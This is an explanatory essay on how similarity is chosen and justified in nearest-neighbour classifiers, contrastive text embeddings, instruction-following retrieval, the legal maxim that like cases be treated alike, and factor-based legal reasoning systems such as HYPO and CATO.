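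Whatever the choice of p, all these distances use the size of a difference and ignore its direction. The new applicant earns less than B, whom the bank refused, and missed a payment more recently, so she is the weaker candidate on both counts. A loan officer would see this as a strong reason to refuse her too, unless something outside the table explained the earlier refusal. Case A gives no comparable reason to approve her, because A was stronger on both counts. Yet the program approves her whenever the units or weights make A the closer case.

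### How many neighbours, and from which cases

So far the program has used only one neighbour. With k set to 2, A and B each get a vote and the result is a tie, unless nearer neighbours' votes count for more. A larger k protects applicants against a single odd decision in the files, but it can harm people who resemble few past applicants. If only three past applicants lived on a disability pension and k is 9, a new applicant who lives on one will have at least six neighbours who did not, and they can outvote the three who resemble her most.

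A program with a fixed k always finds neighbours, however distant. It can instead use a cut-off and count only cases within a set distance. With income in thousands and a cut-off of 10, neither A nor B is close enough to the applicant. The bank then needs a rule for people who resemble nobody on file. It could refuse them, approve them or send them to a loan officer.

The choice of stored cases matters as much as the choice of neighbours. In the loan example, the labels record what the bank decided, not whether the borrower repaid. If the loan officer who refused B was wrong, the program will repeat the mistake for everyone close to B. The bank could use repayment as the label instead, but then it would have no label for B, who never got a loan to repay.

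Makhlouf and colleagues describe a London medical school, St George's, that built an automated system from its past admissions records. Staff had rejected applications with grammar and spelling mistakes, which they took as signs of poor English. Applicants whose first language was not English made more of these mistakes, so the system linked race, birthplace and address with rejection. Later applicants had better English, but the link remained, and an excellent candidate could be rejected because of where she was born. A school that compares candidates with past applicants should also check whether it still agrees with how it treated those applicants.

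### Contrastive training: similarity from labelled pairs

An embedding has no columns that a designer can choose or weight. Developers influence similarity through training instead, usually with a method called contrastive training. They supply pairs of texts labelled as matching, and the training pulls the embeddings of matching texts together and pushes others apart. *Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models* (2025) sets out the usual loss, which is the quantity that training reduces. For a batch of n queries q₁ … qₙ and their matching documents d₁ … dₙ, it can be written as:

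L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log [ exp(s(qᵢ, dᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(qᵢ, dⱼ)/τ) ]

Here s is the similarity score, often the cosine, and τ is a small number called the temperature, which controls how strongly a gap in scores affects the loss. The top of the fraction involves only the query's own document, and the bottom adds up all the documents in the batch. With τ = 0.05 and two documents, a query that scores 0.8 with its own document and 0.6 with the other has a loss of 0.02. If the other document scores 0.9, the loss is 2.13, and training will change the encoder to score the query's own document higher than the other.

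The information about what makes two texts alike comes entirely from the pairs, not from the formula. According to *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (2025), developers of several widely used encoders collected pairs such as the title and body of a web page, the title and abstract of a scientific paper, and a question and its answer from an online forum. Other developers generate pairs automatically, for instance by passing one text through the model twice with small random changes. Legal search tools can learn the same way from pairs that someone has labelled as relevant to each other.

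Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison (2022), in *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions*, worked out what the training aims at. For the loss above, the best possible encoder makes exp(s/τ) proportional to this ratio:

p₊(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))

The numerator of the ratio is the probability that texts a and b come up as a matching pair, and the denominator is the probability that they would come up together by chance. Suppose a bank has letters on four equally common topics, written in two equally common tones, angry and polite. If the developer forms pairs by picking two letters at random from the same topic, the ratio is 4 for any two letters on the same topic and 0 for any others. An angry letter about a lost card then counts as similar to a polite one about a lost card. If the developer pairs letters by tone instead, the ratio is 2 for letters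 in the same tone and 0 for any others, so the angry letter counts as similar to angry letters on any topic. Whoever chooses the pairs therefore decides which letters the encoder is trained to treat as alike, though real encoders only approximate this ideal.

Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, show how much relabelling can change an encoder's results. They used encoders to find arguments for or against a given claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an openly available encoder, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but took the wrong side. They then trained it further, labelling arguments on the same topic but the opposite side as non-matching, and the figure fell to 2%.

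Retraining also made the encoder more sensitive to words such as "supports" and "refutes" and less sensitive to the topic. On another test set, the share of retrieved arguments that took the right side but were about something else rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Sparacino and colleagues reduced this problem in stronger models by using a more varied set of training pairs. They also found that a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and each document together and sorts the results again, can undo the improvement from retraining. When they passed the retrained encoder's results to one, the share on the wrong side went back up to 35.3%.

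Some labels are assigned without anyone judging whether the cases are alike. In the loss above, every other document in the batch counts as non-matching. *PaReGTA* (2026) describes an encoder for notes on patients' hospital and clinic visits. Its training treats two passes over the same note as a matching pair and all other notes in the batch as non-matching. The method did not establish that those other notes were clinically unrelated. If two patients with the same illness landed in one batch, the training would push their notes apart.

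Developers can also make the value judgment explicit. Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025), in *MoralCLIP*, adapted CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions so that a picture lands near its description. They wanted images and texts with similar moral content to be close even when they show different things, so they combined two losses:

L = (1 − λ) × L(ordinary) + λ × L(moral)

The moral part compares labels based on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. It divides the number of labels two items share by the number of different labels they have between them, then rescales the result to run from −1 to 1. If a picture is labeled care and fairness and a caption is labeled care and loyalty, they share one of three labels, and 1/3 rescales to −1/3. The number λ sets how much weight moral likeness gets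 relative to ordinary likeness, and anyone can read it and argue for a different value. The labels are harder to inspect. Condez and colleagues started from about 2,900 images rated by 2,716 people, then used a classifier trained on those ratings to label most of their 15,000 training images. A critic who accepted their value of λ could still reject the five categories or the raters' opinions.

### Can rescaling make cosine similarity arbitrary?

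Even training may not settle the similarity between two embeddings. The rescaling result of Steck and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is easiest to see with numbers. Their models predict how much a user will like a film by taking the dot product of the user's and film's embeddings, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. If a user's embedding is (2, 1) and two films have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), the predictions are 3 and 1, and the cosine similarity between the films is 0.

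If we now multiply the first number in each film's embedding by 3 and divide the first number in the user's by 3, the films are at (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the user is at (2/3, 1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the films' cosine similarity rises to 0.8. If we instead divide the films' first number by 3 and multiply the user's by 3, the similarity falls to −0.8. Other factors can give any value between −1 and 1. The model recommends the same films in every case, but a "more like this" list based on cosine similarity could change completely.

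In matrix form, the model approximates a table X of users and films by X A Bᵀ, where the rows of B are the film embeddings. Replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹, for any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal, leaves the product unchanged because D and D⁻¹ cancel. The result assumes a linear model trained using only dot products, not cosines, with regularisation (the penalty that keeps the numbers small) applied to the product ABᵀ as a whole. The training method that rules out rescaling penalises the user and film embeddings separately, so stretching one and shrinking the other changes the penalty. In a simulation by Steck and colleagues with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, different scalings of the same trained model produced very different pictures of which items were alike.

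Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the proof but objects to the general warning against cosine similarity that Steck and colleagues draw from it. Contrastive training normally scales every embedding to length 1 before computing the loss, which rules out a rescaling like the one above because it would change those lengths. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 only after training does not help, because by then they already reflect one arbitrary rescaling. Steck and colleagues had themselves proposed training on cosine similarity as a remedy, so the two sides are closer than the reply's title suggests.

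Bouhsine's proof has a gap, because stretching one dimension can offset shrinking another. Two films at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) both have length 1. Multiplying their first numbers by 1.22 and their second by 0.71 keeps both lengths at 1 but raises their cosine from 0 to 0.5. But with many films in varied positions, rescaling generally can't keep every length at 1, so the conclusion should hold for any realistic catalogue. *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (2026) supports it with a theorem that training on cosines leaves the embeddings free to vary only by rotation, which doesn't change the angle between any two of them.

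The rescaling problem is therefore serious for recommendation systems trained on dot products, but much less so for text encoders trained on cosines. A developer cannot tell from the embeddings alone how they were trained, because a supplier can scale them to length 1 after either kind of training. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) argues more generally that any reversible linear change to a set of embeddings preserves the information in them but can alter their cosine similarities. Bouhsine himself writes that choosing a distance function "is not a neutral algorithmic decision". Training on cosines gives each pair of texts a definite score, but that score still depends on which pairs the developer labelled as matching.

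### Stating the respect of comparison

A developer can let users specify what to compare instead of building one idea of similarity into an encoder. This approach, known as conditional similarity, applies Goodman's demand that we name the respects in which things are alike.

People agree more about how similar two documents are when they are told which aspect to compare. In *The Critical Role of Aspects in Measuring Document Similarity*, Hossain, Hazra and colleagues (2026) had two people rate pairs of documents and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.50 without a stated aspect and 0.91 with one, such as a particular topic that both documents discuss. Both raters co-wrote the paper, so outsiders might agree less, but the gap is large. Small language models showed the opposite pattern, with agreement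 between two of them falling from 0.49 to 0.22 when the instructions named an aspect. Hossain and colleagues suspect that the models struggled to pick out the relevant passages.

Telling an encoder in which respect to compare cases has no effect if it was trained without instructions. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (Luo and Chatziafratis, 2026) tested this with customer messages, asking whether each was closer to one that expressed the same feeling or one that expressed the same need. On the paper's scale, an encoder that ignores the question scores 100 and one that always follows it scores 200. Encoders without instruction training scored exactly 100, and a small version of Qwen3-Embedding with such training scored 190.

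Luo and Chatziafratis also steered the untrained encoders by giving a language model the message and the question, recording how much attention it gave each word, and weighting the words in the embedding accordingly. Scores rose to between 125 and 158. In a related test with news articles, a simple classifier could identify the country of the events from ordinary embeddings with 94 to 96% accuracy, although articles about the same country did not cluster well. Reweighting the words hardly changed that accuracy but greatly improved the clustering. An embedding can therefore contain a fact that has little influence on its similarity scores, so an auditor who finds a person's gender in an embedding has not yet shown that gender affects which cases count as close.

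Search tools that accept instructions are now common. According to *Every Clause Counts* (2026), early instructions only described the task, such as finding a passage that answers a question, while later tests used instructions that change what counts as relevant for a single query. One of these tests, *FollowIR* (2024), introduced a score for how far a ranking moves in the right direction when the instruction changes. The score runs from −100 to 100, and a tool that ignores the change scores 0.

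Maheshwari, Mysore and Zamani (2026) used this score in *Can Instructed Retrieval Models Really Support Exploration?* to evaluate searches for scientific papers. Each search started from one paper and asked for others with a similar background, method or result. Rankings based on experts' judgments scored 25. GritLM-7B, an encoder that takes instructions, scored 2, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored about 1. GritLM found more relevant papers than encoders that take no instructions, but it did almost as well with a generic instruction that didn't specify background, method or result, so following the instruction explains little of its success. A user who asked for papers with similar methods and saw the better results could easily conclude that the tool had followed her instruction.

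Newer tests show more precisely where instructions fail. Wu and Zhang (2026), in *When Direction Matters*, gave seven retrieval models the same query and the same two documents under opposite instructions. The models had to prefer one document under one instruction and the other document when the instruction changed. These are the average shares of groups in which they got every version right:

| What the instruction changes | Template texts | More natural texts | Expected from guessing |
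|---|---|---|---|
| An attribute, such as the intended audience | 98.6% | 94.3% | 25% |
| Which feature to include and which to exclude | 92.3% | 67.9% | 6.3% |
| The direction of a relation, such as which event caused the other | 1.5% | 8.4% | 6.3% |

On the template texts, the models did worse than guessing when only the direction changed. Wu and Zhang explain that a model usually scores one of the two documents higher regardless of direction. Reversing the relation in the instruction moves the scores, often the right way, but too little to change which document ranks first. A strong reranker did better, at 47% on the more natural texts, and further training helped, which suggests that models can learn the distinction.

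Such reversals matter when the documents are cases. A dispute in which a landlord threatened a tenant shares nearly all its vocabulary with one in which a tenant threatened a landlord, but who threatened whom may decide the outcome. Promptriever had the best FollowIR score of the models in Wu and Zhang's comparison, yet it got none of the template groups fully right when only the direction changed. A tool that scores well on following instructions in general may still fail to follow instructions about direction.

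*Every Clause Counts* proposes splitting the instruction into separate conditions. A small language model rates each document's general relevance and answers a yes-or-no question for each condition, and the program multiplies the results. If a past case scores 0.9 for relevance, 0.9 for involving a tenant and 0.1 for the landlord having made the threat, the product is about 0.08, whereas the average would be about 0.63. A user can see that multiplying lets any one condition rule a case out, see which one did, and object if she thinks it should not be decisive.

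## Why does "treat like cases alike" not say which cases are alike?

Judges and philosophers have long appealed to the maxim that like cases should be treated alike. Nobody can use it to reason from past cases without already knowing which cases are alike. Its defenders generally accept this, but they disagree with its critics about whether the maxim still serves any purpose.

### From Aristotle to Hart

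The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the maxim to Plato and Aristotle. In *Politics*, Aristotle reported a general agreement that equals ought to have equal shares, then asked, "equality or inequality of what?" He answered with an example about flutes. The best ones should go to the best player, even if other people have better looks or families, and even if looks and family are worth more than musical skill, because neither has anything to do with playing the flute.

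Political power is a harder case than flutes, because everyone knows what a flute is for. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observed that people agree that shares should follow merit but disagree about what merit is. Democrats identify it with being a free citizen, oligarchs with wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats with excellence. All of them can accept the maxim, but only the democrats would count a rich fool and a poor genius as alike, provided both are free citizens.

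In *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart added "and treat different cases differently" to the rule. He held that even this longer version is incomplete until someone supplies a standard for which resemblances are relevant. He compared justice to tallness, because "tall" always means above some standard height, but the standard varies, so a tall child may be no taller than a short man.

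Hart thought it was easier to settle which cases are alike when officials apply a law than when people criticise one. If a statute punishes theft without reference to income, a judge must treat a rich thief and a poor thief alike. *Hart on the role of justice in the concept of law* (2022) stresses that the criteria for this kind of justice come from the law itself and need not rest on any wider principle of justice. An official can therefore treat like cases alike while faithfully applying a cruel law. Similarly, a bank that uses the same weights for every loan applicant is consistent even if the weights are unjust.

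### Westen's argument that equality is empty

The law professor Peter Westen went further in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), arguing that lawyers and philosophers should stop appealing to equality altogether. Burton (1982), in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*, sets out the argument before attacking it:

1. Equality means that people who are alike should receive like treatment.
2. "Alike" cannot mean alike in every respect, or the maxim would apply to nobody, and it cannot mean alike in some respect, or everyone would have to receive the same treatment.
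3. It must therefore mean morally alike, in a respect that matters for the treatment in question.
4. Observation alone cannot show that two people are morally alike. To say that they are is to apply a standard for how people should be treated.
5. Once we have that standard, it tells us how to treat each person, and the comparison adds nothing.

The second step repeats Goodman's dilemma about similarity. The fifth is the controversial one. Suppose a bank's standard is to lend to anyone likely to repay, and Ann and Ben both are. The bank should lend to Ann because she is likely to repay and to Ben because he is, so they get the same treatment without the bank having to compare them.

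Equal treatment can also be terrible treatment. Westen quotes the philosopher William Frankena's example of a ruler who boils his subjects in oil and then jumps in himself. The ruler has treated everyone equally, so whatever he did wrong must violate some other standard.

In *The Substance of Equality*, a review of Westen's later book, Waldron (1991) adds that naming the standard still leaves open how finely to measure. Two objects that weigh 15.71 and 16.01 ounces on a scientific balance may both weigh a pound on a grocer's scale. People who say that all adults are rational enough to vote know that adults would score differently on an IQ test, but they think the right to vote should not depend on such differences. Similarly, if a program treats two cases as alike when the distance between them is below some cut-off, its designers need a reason for putting the cut-off there.

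### Does equality still do any work?

Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, replied that Westen had shown only that equality is insufficient, which nobody denied. He argued that equality is still the only concept from which we learn that treating people differently matters at all. Westen (1983), in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals*, answered that equality is empty because of what the word means.

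Equality might determine who has to give reasons. Gosepath (2014), in *The Principles and the Presumption of Equality*, defends a presumption that everyone should get an equal share unless someone can justify a difference with generally acceptable reasons. If a parent is dividing a cake and no child can give a good reason for a larger slice, the slices should be equal. The presumption puts the burden on the child who wants more, but it does not specify which reasons are good.

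Gosepath concedes that this presumption does not follow from the maxim. "Treat like cases alike" applies to cases we already know to be alike, whereas the presumption is meant for cases where we don't know. Drawing lots would also be consistent with the maxim. He therefore argues for the presumption from broader ideas of justice and the equal moral worth of persons.

An example from Waldron shows how a presumption of equality can go wrong. A parent finds the playroom wrecked and has clear evidence against three of the four children, but mixed evidence about the fourth. The presumption of equality favors punishing him with the others, while a presumption of innocence favors the opposite. Similarly, if a bank treats everyone who missed a payment the same, a loan applicant who missed one because she was in hospital could have to show that she is different. The presumption helps people harmed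 by an unjustified distinction more than people who need the bank to make a distinction.

Waldron's own defence of equality is that it can help us choose the standard. He discusses Israel's distribution of gas masks during Iraqi missile attacks, when the government gave them to citizens but not to residents of the occupied territories, saying that there were not enough. He compares three rules for sharing out scarce masks:

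- Citizens come first.
- Rescue workers come first.
- The people most vulnerable to an attack come first.

An official could apply any of these three rules consistently. But giving masks to rescue workers improves everyone's chance of getting help, including people who go without a mask. Giving them to the most vulnerable narrows the gap between, for example, people with a 50% chance of harm and neighbours with a 10% chance. The citizens-first rule offers non-citizens nothing. Waldron concludes that equal concern for everyone under the government's control counts against that rule, though he admits that equal concern does not decide between the other two.

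This is a good reply to the claim that equality never adds anything to an argument, but it relies on the substantive value judgment that everyone's interests count. Someone who rejected that judgment could still treat like cases alike.

Burton attacks Westen's assumption that we can settle the standard before making any comparison. The US Constitution protects "the freedom of speech", but those words don't determine whether a state may punish someone for hanging its governor in effigy. Burton argues that a court has to ask whether this is more like giving a speech against the governor or more like killing somebody. On this argument, if equality is empty because it needs outside help, rules are empty too, and lawyers would have to give up both. Burton shows that people still have to judge likeness after a rule is written, but this doesn't fill the gap in the maxim.

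### How courts changed which products were alike

Burton relies on Edward Levi, who described legal reasoning as "reasoning by example" in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1948). Levi's main illustration is a line of cases about whether someone injured by a defective product can sue a maker from whom they did not buy it. It starts in England with *Winterbottom v Wright* and continues in New York. These are some of the main steps:

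| Case | What was defective | Could the victim sue? |
|---|---|---|
| *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842) | a mail coach | no |
| *Thomas v Winchester* (1852) | a poison labelled as a medicine | yes |
| *Loop v Litchfield* (1870) | a flywheel for a saw | no |
| *Losee v Clute* (1873) | a steam boiler | no |
| *Devlin v Smith* (1882) | a scaffold | yes |
| *Statler v Ray* (1909) | a coffee urn | yes |
| *MacPherson v Buick* (1916) | a car wheel | yes |

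In *Winterbottom*, a coach driver was hurt when his coach broke down. He sued Wright, who had promised the Postmaster General to keep the coach in repair. The driver lost because Wright had promised him nothing. The judges feared that if the driver won, there would be no end to such claims.

Ten years later, a New York court made an exception for a woman who had been poisoned by a mislabelled jar, reasoning that poison puts life in imminent danger. Later courts then had to decide which other products were like poison. They decided that a steam boiler was not but a coffee urn was, although both had exploded under steam pressure.

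After Donald MacPherson's car collapsed because of a rotten wheel, the court could compare the car to the coach in *Winterbottom* or to the poison in *Thomas*. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, read the earlier cases as covering anything that would be dangerous if carelessly made, provided that the maker knew people other than the buyer would use it without testing it again. He noted that the car was built to go 50 miles an hour. The dissenting judge, Willard Bartlett, replied that it had been going only eight, and that a bad wheel at that speed was no more dangerous on a car than on a horse-drawn carriage.

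Cardozo maintained that the principle of imminent danger had not changed, but that "the things subject to the principle do change". One can read the series as judges gradually improving their statement of a principle they had always held. Levi thought instead that they were working out the rule as they compared the cases. In the passage Burton quotes, Levi says that no fixed earlier rule had determined which similarity would be decisive.

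On either reading, the facts about wheels and speeds were not enough to settle the case. The two judges could agree on how dangerous a car was and still disagree about whether a manufacturer should have to pay a stranger for the harm. A lawyer searching for the precedent most similar to *MacPherson* would have had to take a side on that question, because the car was more like the coach as an object but more like the poison in the danger it posed to people who had not dealt with the maker.

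### Where three accounts of analogy put the value judgment

Legal theorists disagree about what judges are doing when they draw such comparisons. An 1896 New York case, *Adams v New Jersey Steamboat Company*, helps show how their theories differ. A thief stole money from a passenger's private cabin on an overnight steamboat. Innkeepers were liable for such thefts even if they had not been careless, but railways with open sleeping berths were liable only if they had been. The court held that the steamboat was like an inn.

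Cass Sunstein, in *On Analogical Reasoning* (1993), argues that judges reach such results through principles at a low or middle level of abstraction. In this case, the principle might be that someone who sells private rooms for the night is responsible for thefts from them. One judge may accept it because it gives owners a reason to prevent theft, and another because guests have to trust the owner. They can agree on the principle without agreeing on a theory of justice, which is a practical advantage in a court of several judges. Caputo contrasts Sunstein's account with that of Ronald Dworkin, who gave deeper moral principles a larger role in deciding cases.

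For Sunstein, judges make the value judgment when they choose the low-level principle, and they may never state their deeper reasons for choosing it. Their agreement may not last, since the two judges could disagree about a railway with locked compartments. Agreement is also limited evidence that a principle is right, because judges from similar backgrounds may all overlook the same thing.

In the more demanding account in Scott Brewer's *Exemplary Reasoning* (1996), a judge infers a possible rule from the earlier cases, tests it against the reasons that would justify it, revises it if necessary, and only then applies it. Suppose she begins with the rule that anyone who carries sleeping passengers must compensate them for theft. This would also cover the railways, so she either narrows it to private rooms or concludes that the railway cases were wrongly decided. She makes most of the value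 judgment during the test, when she decides which reasons are good enough to support a rule. Because she has written the rule down, the losing party can argue against it.

Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin deny that analogy is a distinct method of reasoning. In *Demystifying Legal Reasoning* (2008), they argue that a judge who seems to reason by analogy is either following a rule that an earlier court laid down or doing ordinary moral reasoning. If the innkeeper cases had laid down a rule for all rented rooms, the steamboat judge would only have had to apply it, and the value judgment would have been the earlier court's. If there was no such rule, she had to decide for herself what would be fair to passengers and shipowners, and the inn was at most a helpful example.

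Burton's argument is a problem for the rule-following half of this account, since a judge may need to compare cases to decide whether a ship's cabin counts as a "rented room". But Alexander and Sherwin are right that calling a steamboat a floating inn gives no reason for the decision until someone explains why the resemblance matters. A judge who simply adopted a retrieval program's ranking of the inn cases above the railway cases would skip the step that Brewer considers essential.

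### Is likeness a reason to follow an earlier decision?

Marmor (2004), in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, considers two cases already known to be alike in every relevant respect. If the same reasons settle both cases, the results will be the same without the maxim. The maxim matters only when the reasons leave more than one acceptable outcome.

Suppose that any sentence from 8 to 12 years would be fair for an armed robbery, and one court has chosen 10. Would it be wrong for a second court to give 12 to another robber whose crime was just like the first? He could not complain that 12 years is too harsh in itself, only that someone else got 10. Marmor finds the same problem where a court has to choose between values that cannot be ranked, such as economic efficiency and environmental protection, and where a moral word is vague. For example, a teacher who exaggerates a struggling pupil's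 talents will at some point become dishonest, but nobody can say exactly when.

Likeness matters here only if one person's treatment is itself a reason to treat another person the same way. Peters (1997) agrees with Westen that the usual maxim is a tautology, but distinguishes it from a version like this one, which is not. Peters had already argued in *Foolish Consistency* that equality does not justify following precedent.

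Marmor considers two better justifications. One is that people who can see they are treated like others have less reason to suspect prejudice. He thinks this is a real but weak consideration, since published reasons and appeals probably protect people better. A prejudiced judge can nearly always find some difference between two cases.

Marmor's other justification is predictability. It matters for taxes, because people need to know what their business plans will cost, but he sees no value in letting robbers calculate their exact sentences in advance. Predictability also makes the law rigid. If courts may decide similar cases differently, they can compare the results and allow for communities with different preferences. Marmor ends without a general answer. The second robber, who could spend two more years in prison than the first without anyone being able to tell him why, may reasonably find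 this unsatisfying.

Marmor also distinguishes two kinds of analogy. In strong analogy, the reason for an earlier decision applies directly to the new case, and the court simply acts on it again. For example, if a court has made car manufacturers disclose safety specifications, the same reason may apply to mechanical toys. In weak analogy, the new case falls under a different but similar principle, and the argument for following the earlier case is that the law should be coherent. Marmor points out that one or two rulings cannot support this argument, because any two rulings that do not contradict each other can be made to fit together. A program that copies the outcome of the single nearest case therefore could not justify its answer by appealing to coherence.

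### Does the maxim rule out a driving age?

Everything so far has treated likeness as a yes-or-no matter, but similarity measures usually give a distance. The maxim then becomes a requirement that small differences between cases lead to at most small differences in outcome:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between two cases, f is the outcome, and L is a number that sets how fast outcomes may change. Computer scientists use a condition of this form to define individual fairness. Ben Johnson and Richard Jordan object that a distance-based version of the maxim rules out sharp legal cut-offs, such as a minimum driving age.

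Suppose the minimum driving age is 17, and let f be 1 for people who may drive and 0 for people who may not. Someone who turns 17 today and someone who turns 17 tomorrow are one day apart in age, but their outcomes differ by 1, so the condition holds only if L is at least 1 per day. With L that high, the condition places no restriction on people born a day or more apart, because two outcomes can never differ by more than 1. If we measure age to the second, L has to be far higher. If we instead require that people born a day apart always get the same outcome, then a 17-year-old and a newborn must either both be allowed to drive or both be forbidden, because a chain of about 6,200 one-day steps connects them.

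The mathematics is sound, but there are several ways to avoid the conclusion. One is to change the measure so that people under 17 are at distance 0 from each other and at distance 1 from everyone older. The driving age then passes the test with L = 1. But this measure has the rule built into it, so passing is no evidence that the rule is fair, which is the kind of circularity Westen described.

Another way is to make the outcome gradual. The state could hold a lottery in which the chance of a licence rises steadily from 0 at age 16 to 1 at 18, so the chances of people born a day apart would differ by only about 0.14 percentage points. But two people born on the same day could then get opposite results. It might be better to let young drivers on the road in stages, first with a supervisor and later alone, although each stage would still need a starting date.

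The most convincing reply is to reject the distance-based version as a strict requirement. *Difference and Constitutional Equality* describes a looser test in American constitutional law, which requires legal distinctions to be rational and track real differences. A driving age can pass this test because 13-year-olds and 20-year-olds differ in maturity, even if people born a day apart do not. A fixed age is also predictable, easy to check, and leaves no room for an examiner's prejudice. These advantages can outweigh the unfairness to someone who narrowly misses the cut-off, but how much unfairness they can justify is a value judgment. The case for a sharp line would be weaker if missing it meant losing a kidney transplant instead of waiting a day to drive.

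Nearest-neighbour classifiers break the distance-based maxim too. Suppose a bank compares applicants only by income and has two past cases, an approval at £40,000 and a refusal at £30,000. It will approve someone who earns £35,001 and refuse someone who earns £34,999. The bank could avoid this jump by offering everyone a loan at an interest rate that falls gradually as income rises, but if it has to approve or refuse each loan, some applicants with nearly identical incomes will get different decisions.

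## How do legal AI systems decide that a precedent is similar?

Some legal AI systems compare cases using a list of important facts that experts wrote by hand. Others compare embeddings or give whole cases to a language model, so nobody has to write down which facts matter. A lawyer can read the experts' list and object to an item on it. She can usually judge the other systems only by their results, so somebody first has to decide which precedents they should find.

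### HYPO and CATO

In the 1980s, Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program that argued about trade secrets, meaning valuable information that a business keeps from its competitors. In a typical dispute, a company sues a former employee who took its designs to a rival. HYPO compared disputes along what Ashley called dimensions, such as how many outsiders the company had told. In the 1990s, Vincent Aleven worked with him on CATO, which taught law students to argue from cases and used simpler factors instead. A factor is a fact pattern that favours one named side. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, list all 26 of CATO's factors, including these:

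| Factor | Side it favours |
|---|---|
| The defendant obtained the information by deception | plaintiff |
| The plaintiff took security measures | plaintiff |
| The defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | plaintiff |
| Anyone could learn the information by taking the product apart | defendant |
| The plaintiff disclosed the information to outsiders | defendant |
| The employee being sued was the product's sole developer | defendant |

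HYPO ranks precedents by which factors they share with the new case, without adding up a score. It treats precedent A as closer than precedent B if A shares every factor that B shares with the new case, and at least one more. If each shares a factor that the other doesn't, HYPO leaves them unranked.

*Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) describes how an argument proceeds in these models. Suppose the plaintiff cites a past case that a plaintiff won. The defendant can answer with a counterexample, a case at least as similar to the current one that a defendant won. She can also distinguish the precedent by pointing to a factor that helped the earlier plaintiff but is absent from the current case, or to one that helps her but was absent from the precedent.

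Other differences don't help the defendant. If the new plaintiff took security measures and the earlier one took none, the new plaintiff has the stronger case. The bank's distance formulas had no way to represent which side a difference favors.

### Horty's result and reason models

The philosopher John Horty used factors to work out when a precedent binds a court. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) sets out the two versions of his theory, the result model and the reason model.

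Suppose a plaintiff won a case with three factors. The defendant had deceived the plaintiff (p1), the plaintiff had taken security measures (p2), and anyone could have learned the secret by taking the product apart (d1). The judge wrote that she decided for the plaintiff because of the deception.

The result model uses only the factors and the outcome. The plaintiff won, so p1 and p2 together outweigh d1:

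{p1, p2} > {d1}

The reason model also uses the judge's stated reason. She thought that the deception was enough, so p1 alone outweighs d1:

{p1} > {d1}

A later court must not decide a case in a way that would reverse one of these rankings. Now suppose a new case has p1 and d1 but no security measures. Under the result model, the court may decide either way, since nobody has yet ranked deception alone against d1. Under the reason model, the plaintiff must win, because a decision for the defendant would rank d1 above p1. The models give these answers for some other new cases, where d2 means that the plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders:

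| Factors in the new case | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| p1, p2 and d1 | plaintiff wins | plaintiff wins |
| p1 and d1 | open | plaintiff wins |
| p2 and d1 | open | open |
| p1, p2, d1 and d2 | open | open |

Neither model needs weights. The case with p1 and d1 and the case in the last row each differ from the precedent by one factor, so a program that counted differences would rate them equally similar to it. But under the reason model, the precedent forces the decision in the first case, because the judge did not rely on the missing factor. The second case stays open because the judge never ranked deception against d1 and d2 together.

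The reason model depends on how someone reads the earlier opinion. If a later lawyer persuades the court that the judge relied on both the deception and the security measures, the reason becomes {p1, p2}, and the precedent no longer decides the case with p1 and d1. A reason with fewer factors applies to more future cases. Opinions are often unclear about which facts were essential, so whoever enters the reason into the program may have to decide how broadly the precedent should apply.

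Real courts also contradict each other, which Horty's models do not allow for. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, give an example with the same four factors. In one case, a plaintiff who had taken security measures won, although he had disclosed the secret and the product was easy to take apart. In another, the plaintiff had taken security measures, the defendant had deceived him, and the product was again easy to take apart. This plaintiff lost, although his case was stronger than the first plaintiff's. The result model then requires a court to decide a new case with all four factors for the plaintiff, because of the first case, and for the defendant, because of the second.

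Di Florio and colleagues resolve such conflicts by recording when each court decided and which courts bind which others. A later decision by a higher court can then displace an earlier one. They leave open what makes a precedent relevant so that other researchers can use their own definition. Their method therefore settles the conflict by authority and does not need to determine which of the two precedents is more like the new case.

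### What the list of factors decides

Horty's models don't need weights because someone has already listed the factors and said which side each one favours. CATO has no factor for whether a former employee could earn a living without using what she had learned. If two disputes differ only in that respect, CATO represents them identically. A lawyer could not use CATO to distinguish them and would have to argue outside the program that its list of factors is incomplete.

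The side that each factor favours matters just as much. CATO counts an agreement not to compete in the plaintiff's favour. In California, where courts refuse to enforce most such agreements against employees, a designer might leave the factor out, or count it against a company that tried to impose one. If a new case matches one the plaintiff won except for an added factor, the court must still decide for the plaintiff if that factor favours the plaintiff, but may decide for the defendant if it favours the defendant.

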